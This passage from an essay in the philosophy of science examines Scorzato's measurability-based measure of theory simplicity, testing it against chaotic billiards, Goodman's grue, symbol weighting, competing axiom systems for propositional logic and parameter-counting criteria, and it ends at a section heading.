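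A small calculation, which is not his, shows why. In one version of Ξ, the values 0.120 and 0.407 become the single number 0.120407. Suppose each value is uncertain by 0.001. The first is then 0.119, 0.120 or 0.121, and the second is 0.406, 0.407 or 0.408. The packed number lies in one of three separate clusters:

- 0.119406 to 0.119408
- 0.120406 to 0.120408
- 0.121406 to 0.121408

A single range that covers all three clusters contains 2,003 six-digit numbers, and only nine of them agree with the readings. The range includes 0.120999, for example, which would make the second value 0.999. The supporter of Ξ must either report a range with gaps or give up nearly all the precision of the second value.

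Scorzato argues only that nothing guarantees an unbroken range, but for a single number one can prove that some range must break, however clever the code. On a chart of two independently measured quantities, each reading is a small rectangle. Three other readings can each overlap part of this rectangle and extend beyond it, one above, one below and one to the side, without overlapping one another. If a code gave every point on the chart its own number and turned every rectangle into an unbroken range of numbers, three ranges would have to overlap part of the first range and extend beyond it without overlapping one another. A line has room for only two such ranges, one at each end of the first, so the code must break the range of at least one of the four readings.

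This proof works only if Ξ is a single number. A supporter could use several new quantities, Ξ₁, Ξ₂ and so on, which Scorzato admits would make the law only slightly longer. If there are as many new quantities as old ones, the proof no longer applies.

### A ball on a mushroom-shaped table

In 2013 Scorzato worked through an example of this harder kind. A small ball moves on a billiard table shaped like a mushroom, with a curved cap on a rectangular stem. The ball does not spin, friction is negligible, and no energy is lost when it hits a wall. From some starting positions its motion is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start soon become large. One can still calculate its path exactly, which lets Scorzato prove what is and is not measurable.

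The usual formulation describes the ball by four numbers, together called z. Two give its position q and two its momentum p. The law is

H = p²/2m + V(q)

where m is the ball's mass and V is zero on the table and infinite outside it. Scorzato counts about 35 characters for these formulas, plus a few for the shape of the boundary. He assumes that instruments locate the ball to a millimetre and time it to a tenth of a second. The theory needs only one basic measurable quantity, namely whether the ball is at a chosen point with a chosen momentum at a time t₀. The laws are the same at all times, so the theory can define every other measurement of position and momentum from this one.

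Scorzato then introduces new coordinates, ξ, which equal z at t₀. The ball keeps the same ξ at every other time, so ξ labels each path by its starting point, and the whole law of motion becomes "ξ = constant".

At t₀, one millimetre of position is also one millimetre of ξ. But two balls that travel side by side may hit the wall on either side of a sharp corner and leave in different directions. After a few bounces, balls that started within the same millimetre of ξ are spread over many tiny, separate intervals of position, and a millimetre of position contains balls from many tiny, separate intervals of ξ. An ordinary position reading, translated into ξ, is then a long list of alternatives, which the postulate does not allow for a direct measurement. An instrument that read ξ directly would have to detect whether the ball was in any of many separate places, each far smaller than a millimetre.

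The numbers are easier to follow in a simpler system, a version of what mathematicians call the baker's map, which Scorzato does not use. Its state consists of two decimals, x and y. At each step, the first digit of x moves to the front of y, so x = 0.3718 and y = 0.52 become x = 0.718 and y = 0.352. Let ξ be the starting pair, and suppose that instruments can read two digits of each number. A single reading then leaves these possibilities for the starting value of x:

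| Steps since the start | Separate ranges for the starting x | Width of each range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0000001 |
| 10 | 100 million | 0.000000000001 |

After five steps, the first two digits of the starting x are the fifth and fourth digits of y, so an instrument that reads only the first two digits cannot detect them.

One way to keep the short law is to treat position and momentum as the basic measurable quantities. The assumptions must then include formulas that connect them to ξ at every later time. These formulas become more complicated with each bounce, so the text grows the longer one follows the ball. Adding H and the boundary to the assumptions would stop this growth, since they determine the path at all times. But it would also bring back the original 35 characters, so using ξ would no longer make the statement shorter.

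The other way is to make ξ a basic measurable quantity. After a few bounces nobody can measure it to a millimetre, so the theory needs a second set of coordinates that match the position at t₁, a third set for t₂, and so on. Observers cannot work out one set from another, because they would have to distinguish intervals far smaller than their instruments can measure. The theory ends up with about as many basic measurable quantities as there are data.

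A short clause that declares the coordinates for every time to be measurable would not work as a way to cover all these sets. It would not connect the coordinates for one time with those for another, so nobody could use it to predict where the ball will go. Scorzato does not consider this option.

The corners of the table are important to the 2013 argument because it required only that the range of a reading be connected. In a chaotic system without the jumps that corners cause, a small connected region of positions and momenta stays connected, however much the motion stretches and folds it, so the old condition would not exclude ξ. Requiring convexity would exclude it, at least after enough time, because a long folded strip is not convex. Scorzato introduced convexity because of grue, but it also extends the billiard argument to smooth chaotic systems.

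### Short formulations that survive

The billiard argument rules out the most natural short formulation but not every possible one. Scorzato accepts this, but he thinks we should not assume that a real theory has a trivial formulation until somebody finds one, because nobody has tried to show that Σ can always be a measurable concept.

He gives two reasons to expect that nobody will. The first is that a scientific theory includes assumptions from many fields, and most physical systems can behave chaotically. If chaos rules out a language in one part of a theory, the theory cannot use that language anywhere. The second, which he considers more general but less compelling, is that if the laws are too short for anyone to deduce anything interesting from them, all the consequences must be evident in the basic measurable quantities. So either the theory has few consequences, or it has many basic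 quantities, or each quantity contains so much that some fundamental obstacle probably prevents measuring it.

These are good reasons to doubt that a trivial formulation exists, but they set no minimum length. Even if no one-symbol version of the billiard theory preserves the measurements, a ten-symbol version might.

Scorzato accepts that a theory with few consequences may have a trivial formulation. His example is an idealised solar system with a few bodies in regular, repeating orbits. Ptolemy's model of it might become very short if suitable quantities were chosen as the basic measurable ones.

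Astronomers already use a coordinate that works like ξ, although Scorzato does not mention it. As the Earth turns, a star's direction in the sky shifts by about 15 degrees an hour, but its right ascension, the celestial equivalent of longitude, stays practically constant. A telescope on a clock-driven mount can show right ascension on a dial. Neighbouring directions shift together as the Earth turns, so an uncertainty of one degree is still one degree several hours later, and the error-box never breaks. "Right ascension is constant" is as short as "ξ is constant", but right ascension is measurable, and astronomers do not regard it as a trick.

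The postulate also does not rule out the curve-fitting example from the first section, which compared the line y = x with a cubic that becomes y = u if one defines u = (x − 2)³ + 2. A reading of x = 3 ± 0.1 becomes a single range in u, from 2.729 to 3.331, and every other reading also becomes a single range because u increases smoothly with x. The postulate therefore gives no reason to reject u as a basic measurable quantity. If the theory is only about x and y, the line and the cubic both have a shortest formulation of three symbols.

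In 2013 Scorzato conceded that his measure does not solve the curve-fitting problem, and the move to convexity does not change this. He answers that such examples leave out the other laws of a real theory. If x is a length, it appears in many of those laws, and a theory that used u instead would have to rewrite them or define u, which would usually add more symbols than it removed. This answer is convincing for physics as a whole, but it means that the line is simpler than the cubic only because of the other laws in the theory.

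### Grue at the critical date

In 2013 Scorzato also listed grue among the examples he could not decide with his measure. He considered green and grue equally measurable, so either could be a basic measurable quantity, but in 2025 he argued that only green can be one.

His reason is the split reading that led him to require convexity. Suppose a green emerald is first seen so close to Goodman's date t that the clock is too imprecise to show whether this happened before or after t. The emerald's error-box then splits into a grue piece and a bleen piece. A single box covering both pieces would also include blue emeralds, which the colour measurement has ruled out.

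Scorzato concludes that people measure grue indirectly, by combining a colour with a time. His reason is that a direct measurement near a jump gives one large error-box, while a measurement of grue near t gives two separate pieces. He accepts that grue is observable, since anyone with a colorimeter and a clock can determine it, and he does not object to the sudden change at t, because many physical quantities jump.

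If grue is not a basic quantity, supporters of "all emeralds are grue" must add a definition of "grue" in terms of colour and date to their four words. The total is then no shorter than the twelve words that the hypothesis takes in English. Speakers of the green language need no such definition. Convexity therefore distinguishes the two languages, but the preference for green also depends on counting symbols.

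Scorzato describes a second problem that affects far more emeralds. If someone opens a drawer of unlabelled green emeralds many years after t, they can see that the emeralds are green, but they can't tell which are grue and which are bleen unless somebody recorded when each was first seen. This problem comes from missing records rather than the limited precision of clocks, and it depends on Goodman's definition. In a version that Gärdenfors discusses, a thing is grue if it is green before t and blue after t, so the date of its discovery does not matter.

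A community that had always labelled its emeralds with the date of discovery would not have this second problem. Scorzato agrees that past theories influence what people record, but he argues that the comparison is still not arbitrary, because old records are hard to change. That is true, but relying on them makes the result depend partly on a community's history, as Goodman's entrenchment does.

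### The grue detector

One objection is that somebody might build an instrument that measures grue directly, with a convex error-box. Scorzato replies that people can choose which terms to treat as logically basic, as Goodman did with "grue" and "bleen", but have much less choice about what they can measure directly.

He first considers someone who only pretends to have such an instrument. For example, the manufacturer could seal a colorimeter and a clock in a box whose needle points to "grue" or "bleen". Near t, the needle may point either way for the same green emerald, depending on the clock's error. An honest manufacturer would have to list both possibilities in the manual. The manufacturer could instead claim one wide range, but that range would allow for blue emeralds that the parts inside the box can exclude. Claiming a narrow range would overstate the clock's precision, and some readings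 would fall outside it. Either way the theory becomes less accurate, so it is no longer empirically equivalent to the original.

A genuine grue detector is easy to build if one accepts the wide range. To match the colorimeter's precision, it would need new laws of electrodynamics and at least one new observable quantity. This quantity could not replace colour, because other things, such as leaves, stay green after t, and the grue theory must describe them just as precisely. (If everything green became blue and everything blue became green, "grue" would only be a new name.) The theory's supporters also could not merge the two quantities into one, because the merged readings would no longer be convex. The theory must therefore keep both quantities, which requires extra symbols.

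This reply is persuasive about any instrument we know how to build, but two points, which are not Scorzato's, limit its force. First, the box breaks only for emeralds first seen within the clock's margin of error around t, which might be a millionth of a second with a better clock. Second, perhaps nobody will ever find an emerald within that margin. Scorzato's definition of empirical equivalence covers every measurement that people could make, so the argument still holds, but it may depend on a reading that nobody ever takes.

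The argument also depends on colorimeters working after t as they did before, which nobody can observe until t arrives. Someone who expects blue emeralds could also expect colorimeters to start tracking grue at t. Scorzato can answer that a theory in which instruments change their behaviour for emeralds but not for leaves needs further assumptions, which make it longer. He does not need to prove that instruments will stay the same, since he is not trying to solve Hume's problem. But he cannot exclude grue by convexity alone, because he also needs to count the extra assumptions.

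### Which values lie between others

Whether an error-box is convex depends on which values lie between others, so the postulate presupposes a geometry. That is clear enough for a temperature, but it can depend on the coordinates for several quantities together.

A radar station might locate a ship at a distance of 100 kilometres, give or take 50 metres, with a bearing accurate to one degree either way. On a chart of distance against bearing, the error-box is a rectangle. On an ordinary map, it is a strip about 3.5 kilometres long and 100 metres wide, curved slightly around the station. The midpoint between the two corners nearest the station lies about 15 metres outside the strip. The error-box is therefore convex on the chart but not on the map, even though radar can measure the ship's position.

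Scorzato needs convexity only in the small region around each measurement, where such bends usually become negligible. He uses the same restriction to answer Hernández-Conde, who objected in 2017 to Gärdenfors's requirement that whole concepts be convex. For the radar station, a more accurate bearing would make the strip almost straight. But the postulate sets no limit on how much bend counts as negligible. Greater precision does not make the break in a broken box negligible, since a more precise clock separates the two pieces of the grue reading more clearly.

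For readings such as digits, which have no values between them, Scorzato takes the geometry from the instrument. Two readings are close if the instrument is likely to confuse them. The digit 7 is close to 6 and 8 if a display rounds off a continuous quantity, but it may be close to 1 if someone writes the results by hand. Anyone who chooses the wrong distances will misjudge the errors and make the theory less accurate. The geometry therefore has an empirical basis, and speakers of different languages cannot choose it freely.

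However, supporters of grue could apply the same rule to their own chart, which Scorzato does not discuss. Someone with an inaccurate clock may mistake a green emerald first seen just before t for one first seen just after it. In the grue language, "grue just before t" is therefore close to "bleen just after t". If grue's supporters draw the chart so that these two regions touch, the error-box stays in one piece. Scorzato could reply that they must state this unusual arrangement in their assumptions, which takes extra symbols, while the usual arrangement needs no mention of t. That seems right to an English speaker, but a grue speaker might find their own arrangement too obvious to write down, so one still has to decide which assumptions a theory may leave unstated.

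### What the reader must already understand

People must be able to read a theory's assumptions before they can use them to check a derivation or test a result. The ability to read them does not count towards the theory's length.

Scorzato addresses this problem directly for observations. People learn what a term means when others point to examples, which can never remove every misunderstanding. He therefore includes among a theory's assumptions how reliably different people recognise the same thing. These assumptions lengthen the theory, but they also prevent one person's mistake from refuting it, and experiments can test them along with the rest of the theory. The risk of misunderstanding is small in modern theories because they rely mostly on digital displays. Differences between observers then become one more source of experimental error, which is a good answer for quantities people read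 from instruments.

The measurement postulate does not settle what readers must know about mathematics. A community's mathematics could include a predicate Φ that is true of exactly those paths that a ball can follow on the mushroom-shaped table, a case Scorzato does not discuss. The community could then state the billiard theory as Φ(z), which has four symbols. Position and momentum would still be the basic measurable quantities, so every error-box would stay the same. Nobody could measure Φ, but theories may contain unmeasurable terms, so the postulate does not exclude this formulation.

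Another part of Scorzato's definition does rule out trivially short formulations. A theory's assumptions must include everything needed to derive its results, and nobody can work out where the ball will go from Φ(z) alone. The community would have to write down rules for using Φ, and these would probably be about as long as the original law. This reply is reasonable, but it does not rely on measurement. Members of the community could also object that they don't need written rules for Φ, just as physicists don't need them for a plus sign.

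Scorzato counts the rules of logic and mathematics as assumptions, so he would ask for both sets of rules. But people have to write these rules in some notation, and they cannot explain every notation in another, so eventually they must rely on one that the reader understands without instructions. The reader has the same role as the reference machine in Kolmogorov complexity. Someone who understands Φ without instructions is like U_bad, the machine with a million random bits built in.

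In a footnote, Scorzato suggests that one could add something like measurability to Kolmogorov's theory by distinguishing machines that people can build from those they cannot. This would not exclude U_bad, because an ordinary memory chip can store a million bits. Training people to use Φ does not seem impossible either. The limits on what people can build or learn therefore do not determine which machine or reader is the right one.

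The problem often disappears in practice, because the same readers compare both theories. Scorzato leaves the standard logic and mathematics out of his count for the billiard, since both formulations need them. But this doesn't work if one theory uses mathematics that most readers have not learned. Scorzato's discussion of general relativity in 1919 provides an example. Physicists had made little use of its mathematics until then, and he thinks they could legitimately regard it as rather ad hoc. Einstein and the few others who appreciated how concise the theory's principles were had probably already judged it clearly better than its Newtonian rival.

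## Whether weighting or counting symbols differently changes the ranking

Scorzato's measure counts every symbol equally, so a bracket adds as much to a theory's length as the box in □Ψ = −m²Ψ, although the box stands for far more. Someone could reasonably give the box a weight of ten. Even if measurement rules out every trivially short formulation, the ranking of two theories with 500 and 600 symbols might reverse if some symbols weigh more than others.

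### Heavier symbols

Scorzato answered this objection in 2016 by arguing that giving a symbol a weight of three amounts to writing it three times and counting as before. The weighted length is therefore the ordinary length of a padded formulation that repeats the heavy symbols. Epistemic complexity is defined by the minimum length over a set of formulations that already includes the padded one. The padded formulation doesn't determine that minimum, because the same text without the repetitions is shorter.

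Two invented theories show how far this reply goes. Each uses only the symbols a and b, and neither has a shorter formulation.

| | Theory 1 (3 a's, 4 b's) | Theory 2 (1 a, 5 b's) | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each symbol counts once | 7 | 6 | Theory 2 |
| b counts twice | 11 | 11 | tie |
| b counts three times | 15 | 16 | Theory 1 |

Both padded formulations are longer than the originals, as Scorzato says. But when b counts three times, the padding adds eight symbols to Theory 1 and ten to Theory 2, which reverses their order. Since repeating symbols can never make a text shorter, his argument gives a lower bound for each theory's length, but these bounds do not determine which theory is longer under a different weighting.

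Even the bound depends on the unit. If b counts as one and a as one third, the ratio between them stays the same, but the lengths become 5 and 5⅓, below the original 7 and 6. Nobody can write a third of a symbol, so no padded formulation has these lengths.

Scorzato could make a stronger reply, because he lets each theory's supporters choose its language. If the extra weight belongs to the mark b, they can swap the two marks and use the lighter one for whatever they mention most often. With a weight of three on b, Theory 1 then comes to 4 + 9 = 13 and Theory 2 to 5 + 3 = 8, so Theory 2 is simpler again. Swapping does not always restore the order, though. A theory with three of each mark is shorter than one with seven a's, but with the same weights their totals are 12 and 7, and swapping the marks does not lower the first total.

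Renaming a symbol also fails to remove its extra weight if the weight depends on what the symbol means. For example, someone may think that positing an unobservable particle should add more weight to a theory than using a number. They would add the extra weight whichever symbol stood for the particle.

### Symbols that count for nothing

Some measures give most symbols no weight. Counting only a theory's entities ignores the rest of its text, and Scorzato places counts of quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some") in the same class. He argues that if ignoring a symbol that nobody can remove changes which theory is judged better, it is hard to claim that the symbol should not count.

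Logicians often leave brackets out of their counts, which is harmless because formulas can be written in a notation without brackets. But removing the number 273.15 from the Celsius gas law means either changing the temperature scale or losing the prediction.

This is a good reason to give such symbols some weight, but not to give them all the same weight. A weight of one hundredth would be enough to meet this requirement, and would change most rankings almost as much as a weight of zero. The argument also depends on there having been a decision to reverse. Someone who counts only entities never accepted the ranking by length, so they will not feel that they have overturned it.

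In 2013 Scorzato had already set two conditions for an acceptable measure of complexity. It must include the complexity of defining the basic measurable quantities, and it must assign an expression a higher complexity than any proper part of it. He also assumed that complexity takes whole-number values, so that it cannot grow by ever smaller amounts. These requirements settle the ranking for the billiard table of the previous section. Both short formulations need texts that keep growing, so on any acceptable measure they end up more complex than the usual formulation.

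Scorzato extends his case against trivialisation to many measures at once, but he does not show that they rank real theories alike, which he says is a separate question. He also counts parsimony and Goodman's measure of predicates as acceptable, which is doubtful for simple versions of either. Adding an axiom that uses only existing predicates and mentions no new entities lengthens the text but does not change a plain count of predicates or entities. Such counts give the new text zero weight, which his second condition forbids.

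### How large a difference has to be

Changing the symbols' weights can reverse some rankings but not others. Let the lightest symbol weigh 1 and the heaviest w. Suppose that one theory's shortest formulation has m symbols and its rival's has n, where n is greater than m.

1. The first theory's shortest formulation has m symbols, each with a weight of at most w. Its weighted length is at most wm, so the theory's lowest weighted length is also at most wm.
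2. Every formulation of the rival has at least n symbols, each with a weight of at least 1. Its lowest weighted length is therefore at least n.
3. If n is greater than wm, the first theory is still the simpler one.

A theory of 500 symbols therefore stays simpler than a rival of 2,000 as long as no symbol weighs four times as much as another. If the theories have 600 and 700 symbols, giving some symbols a weight of 1.2 instead of 1 could be enough to change the order. Lengths measured on two universal machines can differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but the difference that weighting can make grows with the length of the theories. If some symbols can weigh up to three times as much as others, a theory of 10,000 symbols is certain to stay simpler only than rivals of more than 30,000. If some symbols weigh zero, there is no guarantee, because no finite ratio covers the range of weights.

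Shared background makes this test much harder to pass. Suppose the assumptions specific to two theories take 100 and 400 symbols, a ratio of 4. If both theories also need the same 2,000 symbols of mathematics and background science, the totals are 2,100 and 2,400, and the ratio falls to 1.14. A small change in the weights might then seem enough to reverse the ranking.

If the background is written in exactly the same symbols in both theories, it has the same weighted length in each and cancels. The comparison is then between 100 and 400 again, and the ranking stays the same for any w below 4. Scorzato usually compares theories in the ordinary language of science, so he can cancel the background this way. But his definition allows each theory to be stated in its own best language, and two such languages may express the background differently, in which case the test has to use the totals.

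The two principles of relativity that Scorzato compares tie at ten words each, but weights can break the tie. Both end with "constant in all inertial frames", so they differ only in "time and space intervals are" for the Galilean principle and "the speed of light is" for Einstein's. If only the words for physical concepts count, Einstein's principle is shorter, with two (speed and light) against three (time, space and interval). Giving "light" a weight of three reverses this. Scorzato does not rely on such a small difference.

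All positive weightings agree on which of two theories is simpler when the text of one contains the text of the other and adds something to it. Many rivals of general relativity fit this pattern, because physicists only know how to state them by stating Einstein's or Newton's theory and adding to it. Scorzato points out that reduction fits it too, since scientists who had to assume two theories need only one after learning that the other follows from it. He grants that these cases don't require a measure of complexity, because a list is obviously longer than a part of itself. He values his measure because it also covers revolutions, in which neither theory's list of assumptions contains the other's and the choice of weights can change the ranking.

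Even this agreement is about texts, and it does not always hold for theories. "All ravens in Europe are black" has six words. Adding the assumption that all ravens outside Europe are black gives a theory that can be stated as "all ravens are black", which has four words, so the theory that assumes more has the shorter formulation. Scorzato welcomes this result because he holds that an addition is not ad hoc if it does not lengthen the theory's shortest formulation.

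### The size of the alphabet

Weighting symbols requires agreement on what counts as one symbol. A Chinese text usually has far fewer characters than its English translation, because Chinese has thousands of characters and English has only 26 letters. In 2013 Scorzato measured length in the alphabet of the theory's own language, so a larger alphabet gives a shorter length.

Counting every character as one makes trivial lengths possible again, without any change to what is measured. If each of the 676 pairs of English letters has its own character, a text of 1,000 letters shrinks to 500 characters. With a character for every block of ten letters, it shrinks to 100. With a character for every possible text of up to 10,000 letters, every theory that fits into such a text has length one. The characters represent only spelling, so the measurable quantities stay the same and no error-box breaks.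 Scorzato's postulate about direct measurements therefore does not exclude these alphabets.

He could answer that the assumptions must include a table explaining the new characters. But nobody includes the English alphabet when counting the length of an English sentence, so he would need a reason to treat the two alphabets differently. Fixing the size of the alphabet, or counting bits, is simpler. A symbol chosen from k possibilities takes log₂ k bits if all have codes of equal length. In the example, grouping letters into pairs then saves nothing, because 1,000 letters at 4.7 bits each and 500 pairs at 9.4 bits each both come to 4,700 bits.

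Both remedies raise the question of weights again. A fixed alphabet has a limited number of one-character names, so someone has to decide which concepts get them and which get longer names. The same choice arises if codes may differ in length, as in Morse code, where E is one dot and Q takes four signals. Engineers save space by giving the shortest codes to the most common symbols. If they measured frequency in existing scientific papers, the symbols used in established theories would get the short codes.

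### Two sets of axioms for the same logic

Propositional logic, the logic of "not" and "if … then", is a good test of different ways of counting symbols because its theories are short enough to count exactly. *Double-Negation Elimination in Some Propositional Logics* (Beeson, Veroff and Wos, 2018) gives two well-known sets of axioms for it, one by Jan Łukasiewicz and the other by Carew Meredith.

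In Polish notation, which needs no brackets, Cpq means "if p then q" and Np means "not p". Łukasiewicz's three axioms are:

- CCpqCCqrCpr (if p implies q, then if q implies r, p implies r)
- CCNppp (if not-p implies p, then p)
- CpCNpq (if p, then not-p implies anything)

They have 11, 6 and 6 symbols, a total of 23. Meredith needs only one axiom, with 21 symbols:

- CCCCCpqCNrNsrtCCtpCsp

Contributors to Metamath (2002), an online library of computer-checked proofs, have derived Łukasiewicz's axioms from Meredith's and shown that the two systems are equivalent. On Scorzato's definition, they are two formulations of one theory and do not compete. Comparing them can still show how much a ranking depends on what one counts. Beeson and colleagues list several counts that logicians use, including the number of axioms, the length of each axiom, their total length, and the number of distinct letters.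 The table adds two more, which the following paragraphs explain.

| What one counts | Łukasiewicz | Meredith | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms | 3 | 1 | Meredith |
| Symbols in total | 23 | 21 | Meredith |
| Symbols in the longest axiom | 11 | 21 | Łukasiewicz |
| Signs for "if" and "not" | 11 | 11 | tie |
| Distinct letters | 3 | 5 | Łukasiewicz |
| Bits, each in its smallest alphabet | 53 | 59 | Łukasiewicz |
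| Symbols after one translation into "not both" | 69 | 73 | Łukasiewicz |

Each system has nine C's and two N's, so giving those signs more weight doesn't change the ranking. The systems differ only in their variables, which occur twelve times in Łukasiewicz's and ten times in Meredith's. But Meredith uses five different variables, which with C and N make an alphabet of seven symbols, at about 2.81 bits each. Łukasiewicz uses only five symbols, at about 2.32 bits each, so his axioms take about 53 bits and Meredith's 59. If both systems use the larger alphabet, Łukasiewicz's axioms take 65 bits, and Meredith's system is again the shorter.

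The last row uses a different primitive connective, D, which can express everything in this logic by itself. Dpq means "not both p and q". "Not p" becomes Dpp, and "if p then q" becomes DpDqq, which means that p and not-q are not both true. Replacing every C and N in this way gives 69 symbols for Łukasiewicz and 73 for Meredith. The ranking reverses because each "then" clause appears twice in the translation, and Meredith's axiom has more long "then" clauses.

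"If p then q" can also be translated, just as correctly, as DpDpq, which repeats the "if" clause instead. Łukasiewicz's axioms then take 63 symbols and Meredith's axiom takes 221, so the gap between them grows from four symbols to 158. Meredith's axiom becomes so long because it has several "if" clauses nested inside one another, and the length roughly doubles at each level.

Scorzato could rightly reply that these translations are clumsy and that he would look for the shortest formulation instead. Jean Nicod found a single axiom for D with 23 symbols, although it needs a stronger rule of inference than the other two systems do. Meredith found another single axiom with only 19 symbols, which appears in Metamath's *merco1* (2011). It uses "if" and, in place of "not", a sign for a statement that is always false. If one counts only the axioms, the minimum for propositional logic is therefore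 at most 19 symbols, and the long translations do not affect it.

A full count must also include the rules of inference, because Scorzato treats them as assumptions. Nicod's stronger rule might take more symbols to write than the usual one. Logicians normally leave the rules out, so the figures of 19, 21 and 23 cover only part of what each system assumes.

Scoring a theory by its shortest translation keeps bad translations from counting against it, but the ranking can still change with how symbols are counted. If two rival theories of physics had the same numbers as the two systems in the table, supporters of each could cite a reasonable way of counting that favours their theory. David Hilbert had the same difficulty with proofs. According to Beeson and colleagues, he considered adding a twenty-fourth problem, about finding simpler proofs, to his list of twenty-three, but apparently left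 it out because "simpler" was hard to define.

### Axioms, predicates, entities and parameters

Counting axioms works least well outside logic, because in a theory that already has ordinary logic, anyone can join all the axioms with "and" and call the result one axiom. Meredith's single axiom was harder to find, since he could not rely on rules for taking an "and" apart. But both count as one axiom, so the count alone does not distinguish them.

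Goodman proposed measuring the number and complexity of a theory's basic predicates. Scorzato objects that this depends on which predicates one takes as basic, which is much the same as choosing a language. Having fewer basic signs can also make the axioms longer, as propositional logic shows. Using D as the only connective requires one basic sign instead of two ("if" and "not"), but a direct translation of Łukasiewicz's axioms is then about three times as long. The ranking therefore depends on whether one counts basic signs, which favours D, or all the symbols in the axioms, which favours "if" and "not" unless Nicod's axiom replaces the translation.

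Some philosophers avoid sorting entities into kinds by looking at what a theory's quantifiers range over, but Scorzato notes that this changes when one reformulates the theory. The number of quantifiers changes just as easily, since "for every point x and every point y" has two and "for every pair of points" has one.

Free parameters are the numbers that a theory leaves for experiments to fix, and statisticians have precise rules for counting them. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion and Gideon Schwarz's both give each model a score, with lower scores being better. If k is the number of parameters, n the number of readings and L the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data, the scores are

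- Akaike: 2k − 2 ln L
- Schwarz: k ln n − 2 ln L

With 1,000 readings, ln n is about 6.9. The penalty for each extra parameter is 2 under Akaike's rule and ln n under Schwarz's, so a parameter that raises 2 ln L by 4 is worth adding under Akaike's rule but not under Schwarz's. The rules differ in how much a parameter must improve the fit to justify adding it. If two models fit the same data equally well, both rules rank the one with fewer parameters higher.

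Scorzato points out that such rules apply only within one parametrisation, which is a fixed way of writing the models with numbers left open. Across different parametrisations, counting parameters can mislead. The straight line y = ax + b has two parameters and the wave y = sin(ax) has only one, yet for almost any set of x-values, some value of a brings the wave as close as one likes to any readings between −1 and 1. Length is a better measure of simplicity here if the theory has to state the value of a, because fitting many readings closely usually requires a value with many digits.

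He thinks that his measure roughly agrees with Akaike's within one parametrisation, as long as each parameter needs its own definition, assumption or measurement. This condition matters because a short formula can contain many parameters. If a polynomial is written as y = Σcₖxᵏ, with k running from 0 to 3, replacing the 3 with 100 adds two symbols to the formula and 97 parameters to the model. The two measures agree only if the parameters' values, or the measurements that fix them, count as part of the text.

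A different possible measure of simplicity is the amount of work it takes to derive results from the assumptions. Scorzato excludes it because a theory whose easier derivations have led to more correct results already gets credit for greater accuracy, and otherwise the advantage is only hypothetical. This seems right for choosing between theories, although easier derivations would give a student of logic good reason to start with Łukasiewicz's axioms instead of Meredith's.

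### Whether the measures converge

Scorzato expects these differences to matter little in practice. He argues that rival theories usually share most of their assumptions and stay close to the usual scientific language, so the measures apply to short and similar texts. A short text must have few quantifiers and few predicates, and he thinks a text with few of both is also short, except in very peculiar cases. All the measures should then usually select the same theories.

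The first half of this claim gives only an upper limit. A text of 20 symbols cannot have more than 20 quantifiers, but it can still have more than a text of 30 symbols. The converse fails for the collection of all experimental reports, which Scorzato uses as his extreme example of a bad theory. Each report states what an instrument showed at one place and time. The collection has no free parameters and needs no quantifiers, so by either count it is as simple as a theory can be, even though it is enormously long.

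When two theories share most of their text and differ by one short postulate each, the shared part cancels and the ranking depends on a handful of symbols. A change of weights can then easily reverse it, as with the two principles of relativity. Similar texts guarantee the same ranking under different weights only if one theory merely adds something to the other.

Scorzato calls his argument "certainly not conclusive" and accepts that scientists may have overlooked a legitimate measure that gives different results. He asks critics to produce one and apply it to real theories. His fallback argument in 2016 was that two definitions have the same consequences if they agree within the errors of estimation, so it does not matter which one people prefer.

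That is true when the definitions agree, but estimation error cannot make them agree. In the example with a's and b's, the order changes even though every number is exact, so better estimates would only make the disagreement clearer.

One could instead treat the choice of weights as a further source of uncertainty. If weights between 1 and 3 all seem reasonable, a theory of 500 symbols has a weighted length between 500 and 1,500. Weighted length then no longer rules out an equally accurate rival of 900 symbols, as the plain count would, but it still rules out a patchwork of 5,000 symbols or a collection of reports with 50,000. This approach settles fewer comparisons, but the results no longer depend on the claim that every symbol should count exactly once.

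In 2025 Scorzato argued that a rival measure with a different ranking is interesting only if someone first finds a case in which epistemic complexity contradicts a broad scientific consensus, and he knows of no such case. This is a fair defence, because he justifies his measure by its success in describing science. But when one theory is a hundred times as long as another, any weighting with w below 100 gives the same ranking, so such cases cannot show that equal weights are right. Showing that would require a case in which scientists agree, the lengths are close and a different weighting would reverse the ranking.

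## Whether the measure matches the choices scientists make

Scorzato rests his measure on its fit with the choices scientists make, so he asks critics for a counterexample. This would be a theory that scientists broadly agree to reject but his rule keeps, or one that they agree to keep but his rule excludes. Open disputes cannot refute him, because they have no agreed outcome to compare with the rule. In those cases, he suggests that scientists should consider the theory his rule favours, but he is then giving advice rather than describing the choices they make.

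### Why he does not appeal to truth

Like Goodman, Scorzato sets aside Hume's problem of induction and looks only for the rule behind the choices we make. He does not defend Occam's razor by arguing that shorter theories are more often true, or at least predict better, because he thinks that argument leads back to Hume's problem. To show that short theories will succeed in future, one has to assume something about the future, and a person who doubts the razor can doubt that assumption too. When people object that his account is merely descriptive, he replies that our best scientific theories are merely descriptive in the same sense.

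He adds that his account passes its own test, since the rule demanding conciseness is itself concise. He admits that this is not enough, because "good theories start with the word *Good*" also passes its own test but describes nothing. A rule favouring long theories would pass too if it were stated at enough length. The account must therefore be judged mainly on its accuracy, meaning how well it fits the choices scientists have made.

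It is also unclear whether being concise counts in favor of a philosophical theory. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, asks what entitles philosophers to appeal to simplicity. Scorzato answers that the philosophy of science is itself a science, with the history of science as its data. This makes his position consistent, but it will not persuade someone who wants a reason to value conciseness in the first place.

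In 2012 Scorzato suggested a modest reason, unrelated to truth, for preferring the shorter theory. If two theories have the same consequences, the shorter one shows that less information is needed to obtain them. A scientist with two formulations of one theory would never discard the shorter, even if the longer had other attractions. The argument is convincing in that case, but rival theories usually disagree about some future experiment, and brevity gives no reason to expect the shorter one to predict the result correctly.

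So Scorzato's account leaves the most practical question unanswered. Fitzpatrick objected to Kelly's account that airline passengers want to know whether the aircraft will stay up. The objection applies more strongly to Scorzato's, since Kelly at least proves something about reaching the truth. Scorzato writes that scientific values are "judged by their historical fruits", among which he counts great applications. If those successes are meant to make us expect more, he is relying on induction after all. Otherwise, he has described a tradition without giving an outsider a reason to join it.

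### Three cases from physics

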